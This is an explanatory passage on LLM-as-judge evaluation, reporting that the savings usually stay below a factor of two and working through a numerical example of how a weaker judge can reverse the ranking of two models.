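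In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the possible savings usually stayed below a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. They clearly exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Sampling the labelled answers from separate groups of questions rarely changed this.

Without correction, a judge that is less knowledgeable than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and passes every answer that matches its own. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and model B gets those 80 right and another 10. A matches the judge on 90 questions, because both are wrong on the remaining 20. B matches it on only 80. The judge therefore scores A at 90% and B at 80%, although B is right more often, and the 20 answers it fails B for are all correct.
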